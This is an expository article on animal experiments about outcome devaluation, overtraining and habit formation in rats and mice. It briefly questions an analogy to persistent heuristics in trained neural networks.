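# Habits That Ignore Devalued Outcomes, Conditioned Reinforcers That Decay, and Persistent Behavior in Trained Networks

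## What it means for behavior to outlast its reward

Much of what psychologists know about reward comes from training rats to press levers for food, changing something after training, and counting the presses. In one standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for a sucrose solution. The experimenters then let it drink sucrose freely away from the lever and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds of this, the rat drinks much less sucrose. When returned to the lever, a rat that had a moderate amount of training presses less than rats that still like sucrose. A rat that had far more training may press about as often as they do, even though it would now refuse the sucrose.

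In at least one sense, the heavily trained rat's pressing has outlasted its reward. Artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, may do something similar, since they can keep following rules learned in training after those rules stop helping. Whether the rat is a good model for the network depends on exactly what the experimenters did to the rat.

In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, a study of inflammation and habit learning, the experimenters began devaluing the sucrose the day after the last training session. On three consecutive days, each rat had 30 minutes with a bottle of sucrose in a clear plastic tub. Half the rats were then injected with lithium chloride and the other half with harmless saline. Over the next two days, every rat took two tests in which the lever from training was available for ten minutes,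 but pressing it produced no sucrose.

The rats fell ill away from the lever, so illness never followed a press. A rat can therefore press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings sucrose and that sucrose is now bad. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gives the usual reason for leaving sucrose out of the test: if sucrose arrived during the test, the rat could learn its new value then, and the experimenters could no longer tell what it had known beforehand.

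### The basic terms

Lever pressing is instrumental behavior, which an animal learns because of what the behavior produces. Salivating at a tone that comes before food is not instrumental, since the food arrives whether or not the animal salivates. A response's outcome is the event it produces in training, which for these rats is the sucrose.

Primary reinforcers are outcomes that strengthen behavior without any prior learning. For example, an animal's first sweet taste already works as a reward, according to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*. A conditioned reinforcer is a once neutral stimulus that strengthens behavior because it was paired with a primary reinforcer. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes an early example from the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, in which a clicking sound that had accompanied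 food later reinforced lever pressing without any food. Dog trainers who use clickers rely on the same effect.

The glossary of *The amygdala* describes a stricter test for a conditioned reinforcer. Experimenters first play a tone before food, with no response required. Then they introduce two new levers. Pressing one produces the tone, pressing the other does nothing, and neither brings food. If the animal learns to press the lever that produces the tone, the tone must have reinforced the pressing, because that lever has never produced anything else. The other lever controls for animals that press any lever available.

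Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that used to follow a response or stimulus, and it also means the resulting decline in behavior. If pressing a lever no longer delivers sucrose, a hungry rat gradually presses less. If food no longer follows a tone, the tone gradually stops motivating the animal. The rat may retain what it learned despite this decline. When reward returns, the behavior usually comes back much faster than the animal first acquired it, an effect that *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* calls fast reacquisition.

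Outcome devaluation lowers an outcome's value separately from the response that earns it, either by pairing the outcome with illness, as above, or by letting the animal eat or drink its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used the second method. Mice had 45 minutes with the flavor of Ensure, a nutritional drink, that they had earned by pressing, and their pressing was then measured with no reward available. On another day, the same mice filled up on a different flavor before the test. Comparing the two days distinguishes a loss of interest in one flavor from general fullness. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had earned than after filling up on the other.

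Those mice were performing a goal-directed action, a response that depends on knowing what it produces and on what that outcome is worth now. A habit is a response that a stimulus or setting triggers and that does not change when its outcome is devalued. The heavily trained rat has a habit because it presses when it sees the lever, even though it would not drink the sucrose it earns. The classic way to produce a habit is overtraining, which means continuing to train an animal well after it has learned the response. The psychologist Christopher Adams showed this effect of overtraining in experiments with rats in the early 1980s.

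The devaluation definition of a habit is narrower than the everyday one. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that health psychologists identify habits by asking people how automatic a behavior feels, while researchers who study skill measure speed. The devaluation definition is more precise than either, but it identifies a habit only by behavior that doesn't change when the outcome is devalued. A confused animal, or one that never learned what the lever does, would also meet this definition.

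### Three things called value

"Value" has at least three meanings in this literature. When the heavily trained rat goes on pressing after the sucrose has been devalued, the sucrose has lost its value in only one of these senses.

The plainest meaning of "reward" is the current value of the outcome, or how much the rat wants sucrose today. Hunger raises this value and illness lowers it, but the animal may have to discover the change. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed for sucrose in a single session and fell ill right afterwards. They pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again in between.

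This does not hold for every response. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in either order, with sucrose after the second response. Some rats got lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session, and others got it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. In the test without sucrose, the rats made ill immediately performed the second response less than the others did, but the first just as often. So a response can persist after devaluation without being a habit, because the rat has not yet learned that the outcome is bad. The three daily pairings in the plastic tubs guard against this, since the rat tastes sucrose again on the second and third days.

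"Value" can also mean the reinforcing power of a stimulus, or how well an animal learns a response that produces a tone or a click. The two-lever test measures this property, which belongs to the stimulus rather than to the food. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks whether an animal that presses for the tone wants it as an end in itself or only as a means, because it still expects food to follow. The two-lever test cannot distinguish these possibilities. The tone's reinforcing power would rise and fall with the current worth of the food only if the animal wanted the tone as a means.

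The remaining meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward. A cached value is a stored estimate of past reward for an act, which only further experience of that act can update. Daw and colleagues describe it as a single number that summarizes the reward to expect in the long run and carries no record of what the reward consists of. A simple rule for keeping such a number up to date is the one that Rigoli gives for the value of a stimulus, and it works in the same way for an act:

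V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V(t) is the stored value on trial t, R(t) is the reward received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the received and expected reward. The stored value rises when the reward is larger than expected and falls when it is smaller.

Suppose that every press has earned a reward of 1, that the stored value of pressing has settled at 1, and that α is 0.1. The rat then drinks sucrose in the tub and falls ill. Because it hasn't pressed the lever, the rule doesn't update the stored value of pressing, which stays at 1. The value starts to fall only when the rat goes back to pressing the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Each unrewarded press reduces the value by a tenth, to 0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.35 after ten presses.

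That conclusion follows from arithmetic, not from experiments on rats. Researchers dispute whether a rat's habit contains a stored number of this sort. *Habits without values* proposes a model in which repetition itself strengthens a response and the animal stores no estimate of reward, so the habit would have no cached value to lose.

### Devaluation and extinction

Devaluation changes the value of an outcome without changing the link between response and outcome. A rat whose sucrose is devalued in a separate tub learns nothing new about the lever, so as far as it knows, pressing still brings sucrose. In extinction, the sucrose keeps its value, but pressing no longer brings it.

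The two are easy to confuse because the test that follows devaluation is run without sucrose. Every rat in that test is undergoing extinction, including those that received only saline, and pressing falls in both groups during the test. The difference between the groups shows the effect of devaluation. When an overtrained rat is said to "keep pressing", this means that it presses about as much as rats that still like sucrose during a short test in which all of them slow down, not that it will press indefinitely. Watson and colleagues warn that the difference between the groups also shrinks as pressing declines, so a long test is more likely than a short one to make an animal look habitual.

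Balleine and colleagues also ran a session in which the sequence of responses earned sucrose again. The rats that had fallen ill immediately after sucrose started at about the same rate as the others, then quickly cut down on both responses, including the first one, which had not changed in the test without sucrose. These rats had very little training with sucrose, so the result is not about habits. It does show how much an animal can learn once it receives a devalued outcome again, and why experimenters leave that outcome out of the test.

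In contingency degradation, the food keeps coming but no longer depends on the response, for instance because the experimenters also deliver it when the animal has done nothing. This procedure is sometimes mistaken for extinction, in which the food stops. Watson and colleagues report that theorists treat indifference to contingency degradation as the other hallmark of habit, although most laboratories test only for indifference to devaluation.

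### The argument from rats to networks

A heuristic in a trained network is a rule of thumb that training has built into its weights, so that certain kinds of input push the network toward a certain answer or act. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), for example, a language model answers "226-68=" using many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the problem and slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158.

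Those neurons are still doing something useful. An entrenched heuristic is one that the network acquired in training and keeps when it no longer serves the rewarded end. The case for expecting such heuristics, by analogy with the rats, goes like this:

1. Conditioned reinforcers lose their power when primary reward stops.
2. Overtrained responses continue after their outcome is devalued.
3. So behavior can outlast the value that built it.
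4. Heuristics in trained networks resemble overtrained responses, and so may persist in the same way.

The first two premises describe different treatments. The tone lost its effect on the animal after experimenters stopped pairing it with food, which is extinction. The habit persisted after they spoiled the food that the lever used to bring, which is devaluation. These results therefore don't show that the habit is more durable than the tone's effect. A fair comparison would put both through both treatments, and the premises include only two of the four results it would need.

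| | Reward stops (extinction) | Outcome loses its worth (devaluation) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned reinforcer | Loses its power (premise 1) | Not covered |
| Overtrained response | Not covered | Continues (premise 2) |

The blank cells matter for step 3, where "value" could have any of its three meanings. Premise 2 is about the outcome's current worth. Devaluation doesn't change cached values, so we can't infer from premise 2 what an overtrained response does when its cached value, if it has one, has run down.

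They also bear on step 4. A heuristic can stop serving the rewarded end because the reward for it stops coming, or because the outcome it produces loses its value and nothing in the network's experience reflects the change. "Persist in the same way" is a different prediction in each case, and the overtrained rat in premise 2 has faced only one of them.

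## How the devaluation test shows that overtrained rats ignore the outcome

Most of the evidence that overtrained responses continue after devaluation goes back to four papers that the University of Cambridge psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published between 1980 and 1983, alone, together or with a colleague. The earliest reported that devaluation had no effect on lever pressing. The later ones showed that the result depended on how much training the rats had and how they earned their food.

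### The steps of the test

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters often start by rewarding every press and then move the rat to a schedule that rewards only some presses. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so the rat might earn a pellet for every twentieth press. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain time has passed earns a pellet, and earlier presses earn nothing. In most experiments the number or the interval varies around an average, so the rat cannot tell which press will earn a pellet.

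The experimenters next devalue the pellets. When they use lithium chloride, they divide the rats into two groups. Rats in the paired group eat pellets and get the injection soon afterwards. Rats in the unpaired group get the same pellets and injections, but on different days, so they have no reason to connect the pellets with the illness. Both groups have then eaten the pellets and felt ill equally often. If the paired rats later press less, neither their familiarity with the pellets nor any lingering effect of the drug can explain the difference.

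Pairing the food with an injection once may only make a rat wary of the food. In the dissertation *The Role Of The Prelimbic, Infralimbic, And Cerebellar Cortices In Operant Behavior*, Shipman (2019) repeated the pairings until the paired rats rejected every pellet. Shipman also gave the pellets and injections in the chambers where the rats had worked, which guards against an aversion that holds only in the place where the rat acquired it.

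Feeding an animal to satiety is quicker, and the effect wears off, so experimenters can test the same animal with and without devaluation. To control for general fullness, they use a second food that the animal did not earn at the lever, as in the Ensure experiment described earlier.

The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. As the previous section explained, leaving out the food prevents the rat from learning the food's new value during the test. It also prevents the food from punishing the presses. Suppose a rat knows nothing about what pressing produces, and the sight of the lever simply triggers a press. If each press brought a pellet that the rat now found disgusting, it would soon press less, just as it would if each press brought a mild shock. The paired rats would then press less than the unpaired rats, and their behavior would look goal-directed even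 though it was not.

Suppose instead that the paired rats press as much as the unpaired ones. They may have a habit, or the aversion may never have taken hold. Experimenters add two checks to tell these apart. In the consumption check, they offer the pellets freely and see whether the rats eat them. In the reacquisition test, pressing earns pellets again. If the aversion took hold, paired rats should now press less than unpaired rats whether or not they have a habit, because the pellets no longer reward them and may even punish them. If a rat pressed normally in the test without food, but refuses the pellets and won't press for them once they return, that is good evidence of a habit.

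To show that overtraining matters, experimenters must also compare how much the aversion reduces pressing in lightly and heavily trained rats. Heavily trained rats often press faster to begin with, so a high rate of pressing for a disgusting pellet proves little. Suppose, with invented figures, that lightly trained rats press 10 times a minute if they like the pellets and 5 times if they don't, while heavily trained rats press 16 and 15 times. The aversion has reduced pressing by five presses a minute in the lightly trained rats and by only one in the heavily trained rats. The difference between these two reductions has to be larger than chance would produce.

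### How the overtraining effect emerged

Adams stated the 1980 paper's finding in its title: *Post-conditioning devaluation of an instrumental reinforcer has no effect on extinction performance*. The result fitted a theory of reward, going back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, in which food only strengthens the link between a situation and a response. On this theory, the rat presses because food followed pressing in the past, without expecting food, so pairing the food with illness should not reduce its pressing in extinction.

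Adams and Dickinson reported a different result in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of pellet, and occasionally delivered another type regardless of what the rats did. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the earned pellets, and others to the free ones. In the test without food, rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the others. The design is strong because all the rats had been ill and had come to dislike a food they used to eat in the chamber. They differed only in whether pressing had produced that food, so they must have learned which pellet the lever delivered.

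Devaluation reduced the pressing but did not eliminate it. Dickinson later wrote, in a recollection reproduced in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, that some residual pressing seemed "impervious to outcome devaluation" and that the experimenters suspected it was habitual. If so, even a lightly trained rat presses partly for the pellets and partly out of habit, and training changes the proportions.

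There is still little evidence that this leftover pressing is habit. Shipman temporarily silenced part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, in rats that had learned two responses, both still goal-directed. This reduced responding only in rats that had an aversion to the pellets, as expected if the silenced part supported habit and these rats were responding only from habit. But when Shipman trained other rats on a single response until it became a habit, silencing the same part had no effect.

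If training shifts the balance towards habit, devaluation should have less effect as training goes on. Adams tested this in the five experiments of the 1982 paper. The best-known comparison is between rats that had made 100 rewarded presses and rats that had made 500. In the test without food, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than controls after 100 rewarded presses, but about as much as controls after 500. People usually mean this result when they say that overtraining produces habits. It may also reconcile the conflicting papers of 1980 and 1981, since both results could be correct for rats at different stages of training.

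A rat can make five hundred lever presses in only a few sessions. In some later experiments, responses remained goal-directed after well over a thousand rewards, so the number from 1982 is specific to the conditions of that experiment.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams showed in 1983 that the schedule of reward also matters. Rats that had earned their food on a ratio schedule pressed less after the food was paired with illness, but rats that had earned it on an interval schedule did not. In a 2013 experiment that Shipman reviews, Gremel and Costa found the same contrast within individual mice, which pressed a lever on a ratio schedule in one setting and on an interval schedule in another. The same mouse was goal-directed in the ratio setting and habitual in the interval setting, so differences between mice cannot explain the contrast.

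### Dickinson's explanation

In 1985 Dickinson proposed a single explanation for the effects of overtraining and of schedule. On this account, a rat's pressing is goal-directed to the extent that the rat experiences a correlation between how fast it presses and how often food arrives. When that correlation weakens, pressing becomes autonomous, meaning it no longer depends on the value of the food.

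The two schedules differ sharply in this respect. On a ratio schedule that pays for every N presses on average, a rat that presses B times a minute earns

rewards per minute = B / N

so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, the rat must wait for the interval to pass and then make one more press. If the interval averages T minutes and the presses come at random moments, the next press takes another 1/B minutes on average, and the rat earns

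rewards per minute = 1 / (T + 1/B)

The table works this out for a ratio of 20 presses and an interval of 30 seconds.

| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute on the ratio schedule | Rewards per minute on the interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.90 |

On the interval schedule, a rat that presses four times as fast gets only about 14 percent more food, and it can never earn more than two rewards a minute. Pressing faster therefore barely raises its reward rate over most of the range in which rats press. Dickinson's account correctly implies that such a rat should form a habit sooner.

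On this account, overtraining matters because it can weaken the correlation that a rat experiences between pressing and reward, even on a ratio schedule. Early in training, a rat presses irregularly. It gets no pellets when it pauses and several when it presses a lot, so it experiences the correlation. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate throughout the session. The ratio schedule still delivers more pellets for faster pressing, but a rat that never varies its pace doesn't experience this.

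Dickinson's account is simple, but it came after the experiments it explains, so they support it less than a successful prediction would. Ratio and interval schedules also differ in other ways. An interval schedule, unlike a ratio schedule, rewards waiting, because the longer a rat has paused, the more likely its next press is to earn food. The 1983 result therefore shows that something about interval schedules favors habits, but not that the correlation is responsible. Overtrained rats also eat more of the food, and *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* traced resistance to a change in the food's value to this extra experience of the food, not to the extra pressing.

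### Two kinds of control in the brain

Behavior alone doesn't show whether a habit is a separate kind of control or just goal-directed action that has become sluggish. Brain experiments can help decide, because if the two kinds of control depend on different circuits, it should be possible to disrupt either one and leave the other working.

Researchers have focused mostly on two pairs of brain regions. The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, contains the prelimbic cortex and, below it, the infralimbic cortex. The upper part of the striatum, which is deeper in the brain, has an inner, dorsomedial region and an outer, dorsolateral one. According to the usual scheme, the prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum support goal-directed action, while the infralimbic cortex and dorsolateral striatum support habit.

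Shipman describes an early lesion experiment in which each rat spent 20 sessions learning to press a lever in one chamber and 5 sessions learning to press a different lever in another, for a different food. The experimenters then devalued one of the foods by giving the rat free access to it for an hour. In rats with intact brains, devaluation reduced pressing on the lightly trained lever but not on the heavily trained one. Damage to the prelimbic cortex before training made rats ignore devaluation even on the lightly trained lever, while damage to the infralimbic cortex left them sensitive to it even on the heavily trained lever. Because the two lesions had opposite effects, a general impairment of learning or appetite cannot account for both.

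However, a rat can ignore devaluation for more than one reason. Shipman notes that rats with prelimbic damage press little whether or not the food has been devalued, typically about as much as intact rats press for a devalued food. The lesion seems to remove the extra pressing that comes from wanting the food, without strengthening any habit. An overtrained rat that presses vigorously for food it dislikes also meets the test's criterion for habit, though it behaves quite differently.

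Damaging the prelimbic cortex before training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but damaging or temporarily silencing it after training, just before the test, often has no effect. This suggests that rats need the prelimbic cortex mainly to learn what the lever produces. Silencing the infralimbic cortex during the test, by contrast, can make an overtrained response goal-directed again.

This last finding is hard to reconcile with one reading of Dickinson's account, in which overtraining erases the rat's knowledge that pressing produced pellets. A rat needs that knowledge to press less for a devalued pellet in a test without pellets, and silencing part of the brain for a few minutes could hardly restore it if it were gone. The knowledge apparently survives overtraining, and the habit overrides it. A weak correlation between pressing and reward may still help determine whether the habit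 or this knowledge controls pressing, but it doesn't seem to make the rat forget what the lever does.

Shipman and three colleagues complicated the usual scheme in a 2018 study, which forms a chapter of the dissertation. Rats learned to press a lever in one setting and pull a chain in another, both for sucrose pellets. One response was trained extensively, with about 1,440 rewards, and the other lightly, with about 240. The experimenters were surprised that an aversion to the pellets reduced both responses, which meant that even the extensively trained one was still goal-directed. They then used drugs to temporarily suppress nerve cells in one brain region at a time. In the first experiment, with 48 rats, suppressing the prelimbic cortex reduced only the lightly trained response. In the second, suppressing the infralimbic cortex reduced only the extensively trained one.

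Under the usual account, silencing the infralimbic cortex should not have reduced a goal-directed response, and silencing the prelimbic cortex should have reduced both responses. The results make more sense if one region is involved early in training and the other late, whether or not the late stage produces a habit. In most earlier experiments, the heavily trained response was also the habitual one, so those experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

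Other evidence on whether the infralimbic cortex supports habit is mixed. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress the region in mice at the moment of each habitual press, and the mice became sensitive again to a change in what pressing produced. This fits the view that the region supports habit. But in one experiment in *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, silencing the region turned a goal-directed action into a habit, the opposite of what that view predicts. The region may help an animal switch between goal-directed and habitual control in either direction.

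The anatomical connections also only partly match the pairing of regions. The prelimbic cortex is connected to the dorsomedial striatum, and Shipman found that silencing this pathway reduced lightly trained responding. However, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review, reports no known direct projection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, so the two supposed halves of the habit circuit would have to communicate through other areas. There is good evidence for two separable kinds of control, but it is doubtful that the infralimbic cortex belongs to one of them. The evidence for the dorsolateral striatum is more consistent. For instance, Gremel and Costa found that habitual pressing in mice depended on it, while goal-directed pressing depended on the orbitofrontal cortex, another part of the frontal lobe.

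### The effect in recent experiments with mice

Overtraining has produced the same pattern in recent experiments with mice. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with short training pressed less in the test than at the end of training, but only on the lever that had earned the devalued reward. Mice with extended training showed no selective drop. But they also pressed less overall than the briefly trained mice, which left less room for devaluation to reduce their pressing.

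The February 2026 study *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* offers a fuller demonstration. The experimenters held each mouse's head still so that later studies could watch the same nerve cells through a microscope as a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever with their forelimbs for diluted Ensure in daily one-hour sessions. At first, every press earned a reward. Once a mouse had made 50 presses in a session two days in a row, which took about five days on average, it spent a day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds and then moved to one averaging 30 seconds. The limited-training group spent two days on this last schedule and the overtrained group spent seven, so overtraining added five sessions to the roughly eight that the limited-training group received.

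The 27 mice then took the two satiety tests described earlier, each lasting ten minutes. To allow for differences in how much individual mice pressed, the experimenters calculated an index:

devaluation index = presses when devalued / (presses when devalued + presses when valued)

A mouse that made 30 presses after filling up on its usual flavor and 70 after filling up on the other would score 0.3, while a mouse completely indifferent to devaluation would score 0.5. Unlike the mice with limited training, overtrained mice showed no reliable difference between the two days (p = 0.63). That large p-value alone would not establish that the overtrained mice had changed. Comparing the groups directly gives stronger evidence, because the effect of devaluation differed between them by far more than chance would readily produce (p < 0.0001).

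Both groups worked on the same interval schedule, so this experiment separates the effect of training length from that of schedule type, which a comparison of ratio and interval schedules cannot do. The weak link between effort and reward on an interval schedule was evidently not enough to make the briefly trained mice habitual. Dickinson's account is consistent with this, because these mice had recently spent several days on a schedule that rewarded every press and may not yet have settled into a steady rate of pressing.

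The check on devaluation was weaker than it could have been. The experimenters confirmed that mice would avoid a flavor they had filled up on, but they tested this in eight other mice, after 90 minutes of feeding instead of 45. Feeding for 45 minutes was enough to change how the mice with limited training behaved at the lever. It may have had less effect on mice that had been drinking Ensure for longer, although both groups drank similar amounts beforehand.

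The experimenters also made pressing counterproductive. Ensure now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press reset the timer. Overtrained mice pressed more than mice with limited training and earned less Ensure as a result. They still pressed more the next day, in a ten-minute test without any reward. This procedure, known as omission, changes what pressing produces but not the value of the Ensure, so it tests something different from devaluation.

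In a further experiment with 39 mice, the team silenced the dorsolateral striatum, using a virus to give nerve cells there a receptor that suppresses them when a particular drug is present. Control mice received a virus without the receptor, and every mouse received the drug before testing, so the drug alone could not explain a difference between the groups. Overtrained controls again showed no reliable effect of devaluation (p = 0.26). Overtrained mice with the silenced striatum pressed less on the devalued day (p = 0.01), and they also cut back when pressing delayed the Ensure. As with the infralimbic cortex, sensitivity returned without retraining, which suggests that these mice had known all along what the lever produced.

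The devaluation test provides somewhat weaker support than the omission test. Silencing changed the devaluation index in overtrained mice in particular, but this interaction only narrowly reached significance (p = 0.048), whereas the corresponding result for omission was much clearer (p = 0.001). The 27 mice in the main comparison also included controls from the striatum experiment, so the two experiments are not independent demonstrations that overtraining makes mice insensitive to devaluation. And because the overtrained mice had five more days of both drinking Ensure and pressing for it, we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two made them habitual.

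## When overtraining does not produce a habit, and other reasons for insensitivity

The evidence that overtraining produces habits is mixed. Some rats still press less for food they have come to dislike after heavy training, others press just as much after very little training, and most attempts to produce the overtraining effect in people have failed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) nevertheless describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, and notes that theorists have used it as a key test of their models.

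### Heavily trained animals that stay goal-directed

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla published a well-known counterexample in 1985, three years after Adams reported the overtraining effect. Their rats learned two responses, each earning a different food. After extensive training, devaluing one food reduced the response that earned it by at least as much as after less training.

Later work suggests that the second response matters. In 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats extended training on an interval schedule with two levers available at once, each delivering a different food. These rats stayed goal-directed. Other rats, which had a single lever and received the second food regardless of what they did, formed habits. Both groups received both foods, so variety in the diet cannot explain the difference. Dickinson's account can explain it, because a rat with two levers keeps switching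 between them. Its rate of pressing on each lever therefore keeps changing, and it continues to experience the correlation between pressing and food.

However, a second lever does not always prevent habits. The mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* pressed two levers for two rewards and still became insensitive to devaluation with extended training. A tone and a light marked the lever that would deliver a reward, and pressing the wrong one ended the trial. The mice therefore had no free choice between rewards, which may be why the second lever didn't keep them goal-directed.

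Long training on one schedule also does not always produce a habit. In 2021 Garr and colleagues trained rats on ratio schedules and found that the outcome's control over pressing did not weaken with practice and even appeared to grow. Dickinson's account allows for goal-directed pressing on a ratio schedule as long as the rat's pace varies, but it does not obviously explain why that control would get stronger.

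### Predictable rewards and attention

In 2018, Eric Thrailkill, Mark Bouton and colleagues published experiments that are harder to reconcile with Dickinson's account, because the experiments used an interval schedule, which is supposed to favor habits. A tone came on for 30 seconds at a time. Pressing earned pellets only during the tone, on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. The rats soon pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and much less without it.

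Groups of rats had 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and an aversion to the pellets reduced pressing in every group. The rats with 66 sessions had experienced about 1,054 pairings of a press with a pellet, whereas about 360 can be enough to produce a habit when a lever is available throughout a long session.

The same schedule did produce a habit when the tone lasted eight minutes. A longer tone gives the rat more time to press without interruption, but it also guarantees some food, whereas only about half of the 30-second tones had included any. To separate these explanations, the experimenters went back to 30-second tones. They matched the total number of rewarded presses across two groups, but one group earned at least one pellet in every tone and the other earned pellets in only half of them. The rats that earned food in every tone formed a habit, and the others stayed goal-directed. In 2021 the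 team found the same contrast with six-second tones.

In both groups, the rats pressed and received food when the tone was on, and rarely did either when it was off. Pressing was therefore closely correlated with food over a whole session in both groups. Only one group formed a habit, so a weak correlation between pressing and food cannot be the only cause of habits.

Thrailkill and Bouton explain the result by attention. They start from a theory that John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980, according to which animals pay less attention to a cue as its consequences become better predicted. In its simplest form, the theory sets attention on the next trial equal to the size of the last surprise:

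attention(t+1) = |R(t) − V(t)|

As before, R(t) is the reward on trial t, but V(t) is now the reward the animal expects from the cue. If a tone always brings a reward of 1, V(t) rises to 1 and attention falls to 0. If the tone brings that reward on half the trials, V(t) settles at around 0.5. R(t) is then about 0.5 above or below V(t) on every trial, so the animal continues to be surprised and its attention does not fade.

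Thrailkill and Bouton propose that the same thing happens to the animal's attention to its own behavior. Once food is fully predictable, the rat stops attending to what it is doing, and a response made without attention is a habit. Overtraining would then produce habits only where it makes food predictable, which would explain why 66 sessions with an unreliable tone did not produce one. In an ordinary experiment without tones, the chamber itself may serve as the cue, and every session there brings food.

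At least one finding doesn't fit this account. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* uses a procedure in which rats wait for a lever to slide into the chamber and then press it five times for a reward. When Thrailkill and colleagues used lever insertion as the cue, rats formed a habit even if only half of the insertions led to food. The team suggested that an arriving lever is so noticeable that unrewarded trials weaken its effect less. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to test, because any failed prediction can be attributed to a noticeable cue.

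*Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* (2020) suggests that attention depends on more than predictability. When food becomes available exactly 60 seconds after the last reward, a rat has to keep track of time, and rats on such schedules tend not to form habits. The experimenters added cues so that the rats no longer had to track time, without changing how predictable the food was, and a habit developed. Both lines of work infer attention from the demands of the task, so measuring the rat's attention directly would be a stronger test.

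### Defining a habit by what the animal fails to do

Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats at four points in training instead of the usual two. The rats pressed a lever for pellets on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. Separate groups of 10 or 11 rats had 2, 8 or 16 sessions, and the 16-session group then continued to 31. Before each test, the rats filled up on either the pellets or ordinary chow. Filling up on pellets clearly reduced pressing after 16 sessions (p < 0.0005), but had no reliable effect after 2 sessions (p = 0.99), 8 sessions (p = 0.38) or 31 sessions (p = 0.18).

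The rats with two sessions met the usual criterion for a habit, which is hard to explain if habits come from long practice. In a further test, the experimenters offered each rat its familiar lever alongside an unfamiliar one, with no food from either. Rats with 31 sessions pressed the familiar lever almost exclusively, but rats with two sessions did not reliably prefer it. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that these less trained rats were still exploring. Most other experiments have found goal-directed behavior after very little training, and the team wonders whether its albino strain learns slowly.

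The insensitivity after 31 sessions is weaker evidence than it looks. An experiment that compares each of ten rats with itself has a good chance of detecting an effect of devaluation only if the average effect is about as large as its standard deviation across rats. The effect at 31 sessions was a little under half that size. Devaluation could therefore have reduced pressing moderately without producing a significant result.

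Both problems are examples of a general objection to the devaluation test, which Watson and colleagues set out in detail. The test identifies a habit by the animal's failure to press less after the food is devalued. As the first section noted, confusion or ignorance of what the lever does can produce the same result. So can trying other things once the food has stopped. Animal experiments are also often small, and finding no significant difference between devalued and valued food does not show that there is none.

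One reply comes from the brain experiments described in the previous section. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation again, and it is hard to see why it would do so if the mice had been confused or hadn't learned what the lever does. But this supports the habit interpretation only where experimenters have run such a check, and doesn't show that every insensitive rat in other laboratories has a habit.

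Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, offer a test that gives positive evidence of a habit. If a stimulus triggers a habit, different stimuli should trigger different habits. They trained rats with two cues that signaled which of two responses would earn food, and both responses earned the same food. Devaluing the food did not reduce the rats' responding, and they kept making the correct response to each cue. A confused or apathetic rat would not match its responses to the cues. A goal-directed rat might, but it should respond less once it dislikes the food.

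This answers the first part of the objection well, but the statistical part remains because the experiment still relies on finding no effect of devaluation. Larger samples would help, as would reporting how large an effect the data can rule out.

### Learning that the food has changed

A goal-directed rat may also ignore devaluation because it has not yet discovered that the food is bad. This seems to have happened in the two-response experiment by Balleine and colleagues described in the first section. With eight rats in each group, illness reduced the second response (F(1,14) = 11.9) but had no detectable effect on the first (F < 1). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, so a value below 1 means the groups differed no more than expected by chance.

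On its own, this result might mean that the first response had become a habit, or that it had never depended on sucrose. A second experiment provides evidence against both. The experimenters made all 16 rats ill straight after the sucrose session. The next day they removed the lever and chain, and delivered 30 small amounts of sucrose to half the rats and 30 of water to the others. In the test that followed, rats that had tasted sucrose again performed the first response less than rats that had tasted water (F(1,14) = 7.0). The two groups did not differ on the second response.

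The lever and chain were absent when the rats re-tasted the sucrose, so the rats could learn only that sucrose now tasted bad. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning: an animal learns what an outcome is worth by consuming it in its present state. Re-tasting apparently hadn't just strengthened the aversion, because both groups cut back to a similar extent when responding later earned sucrose again.

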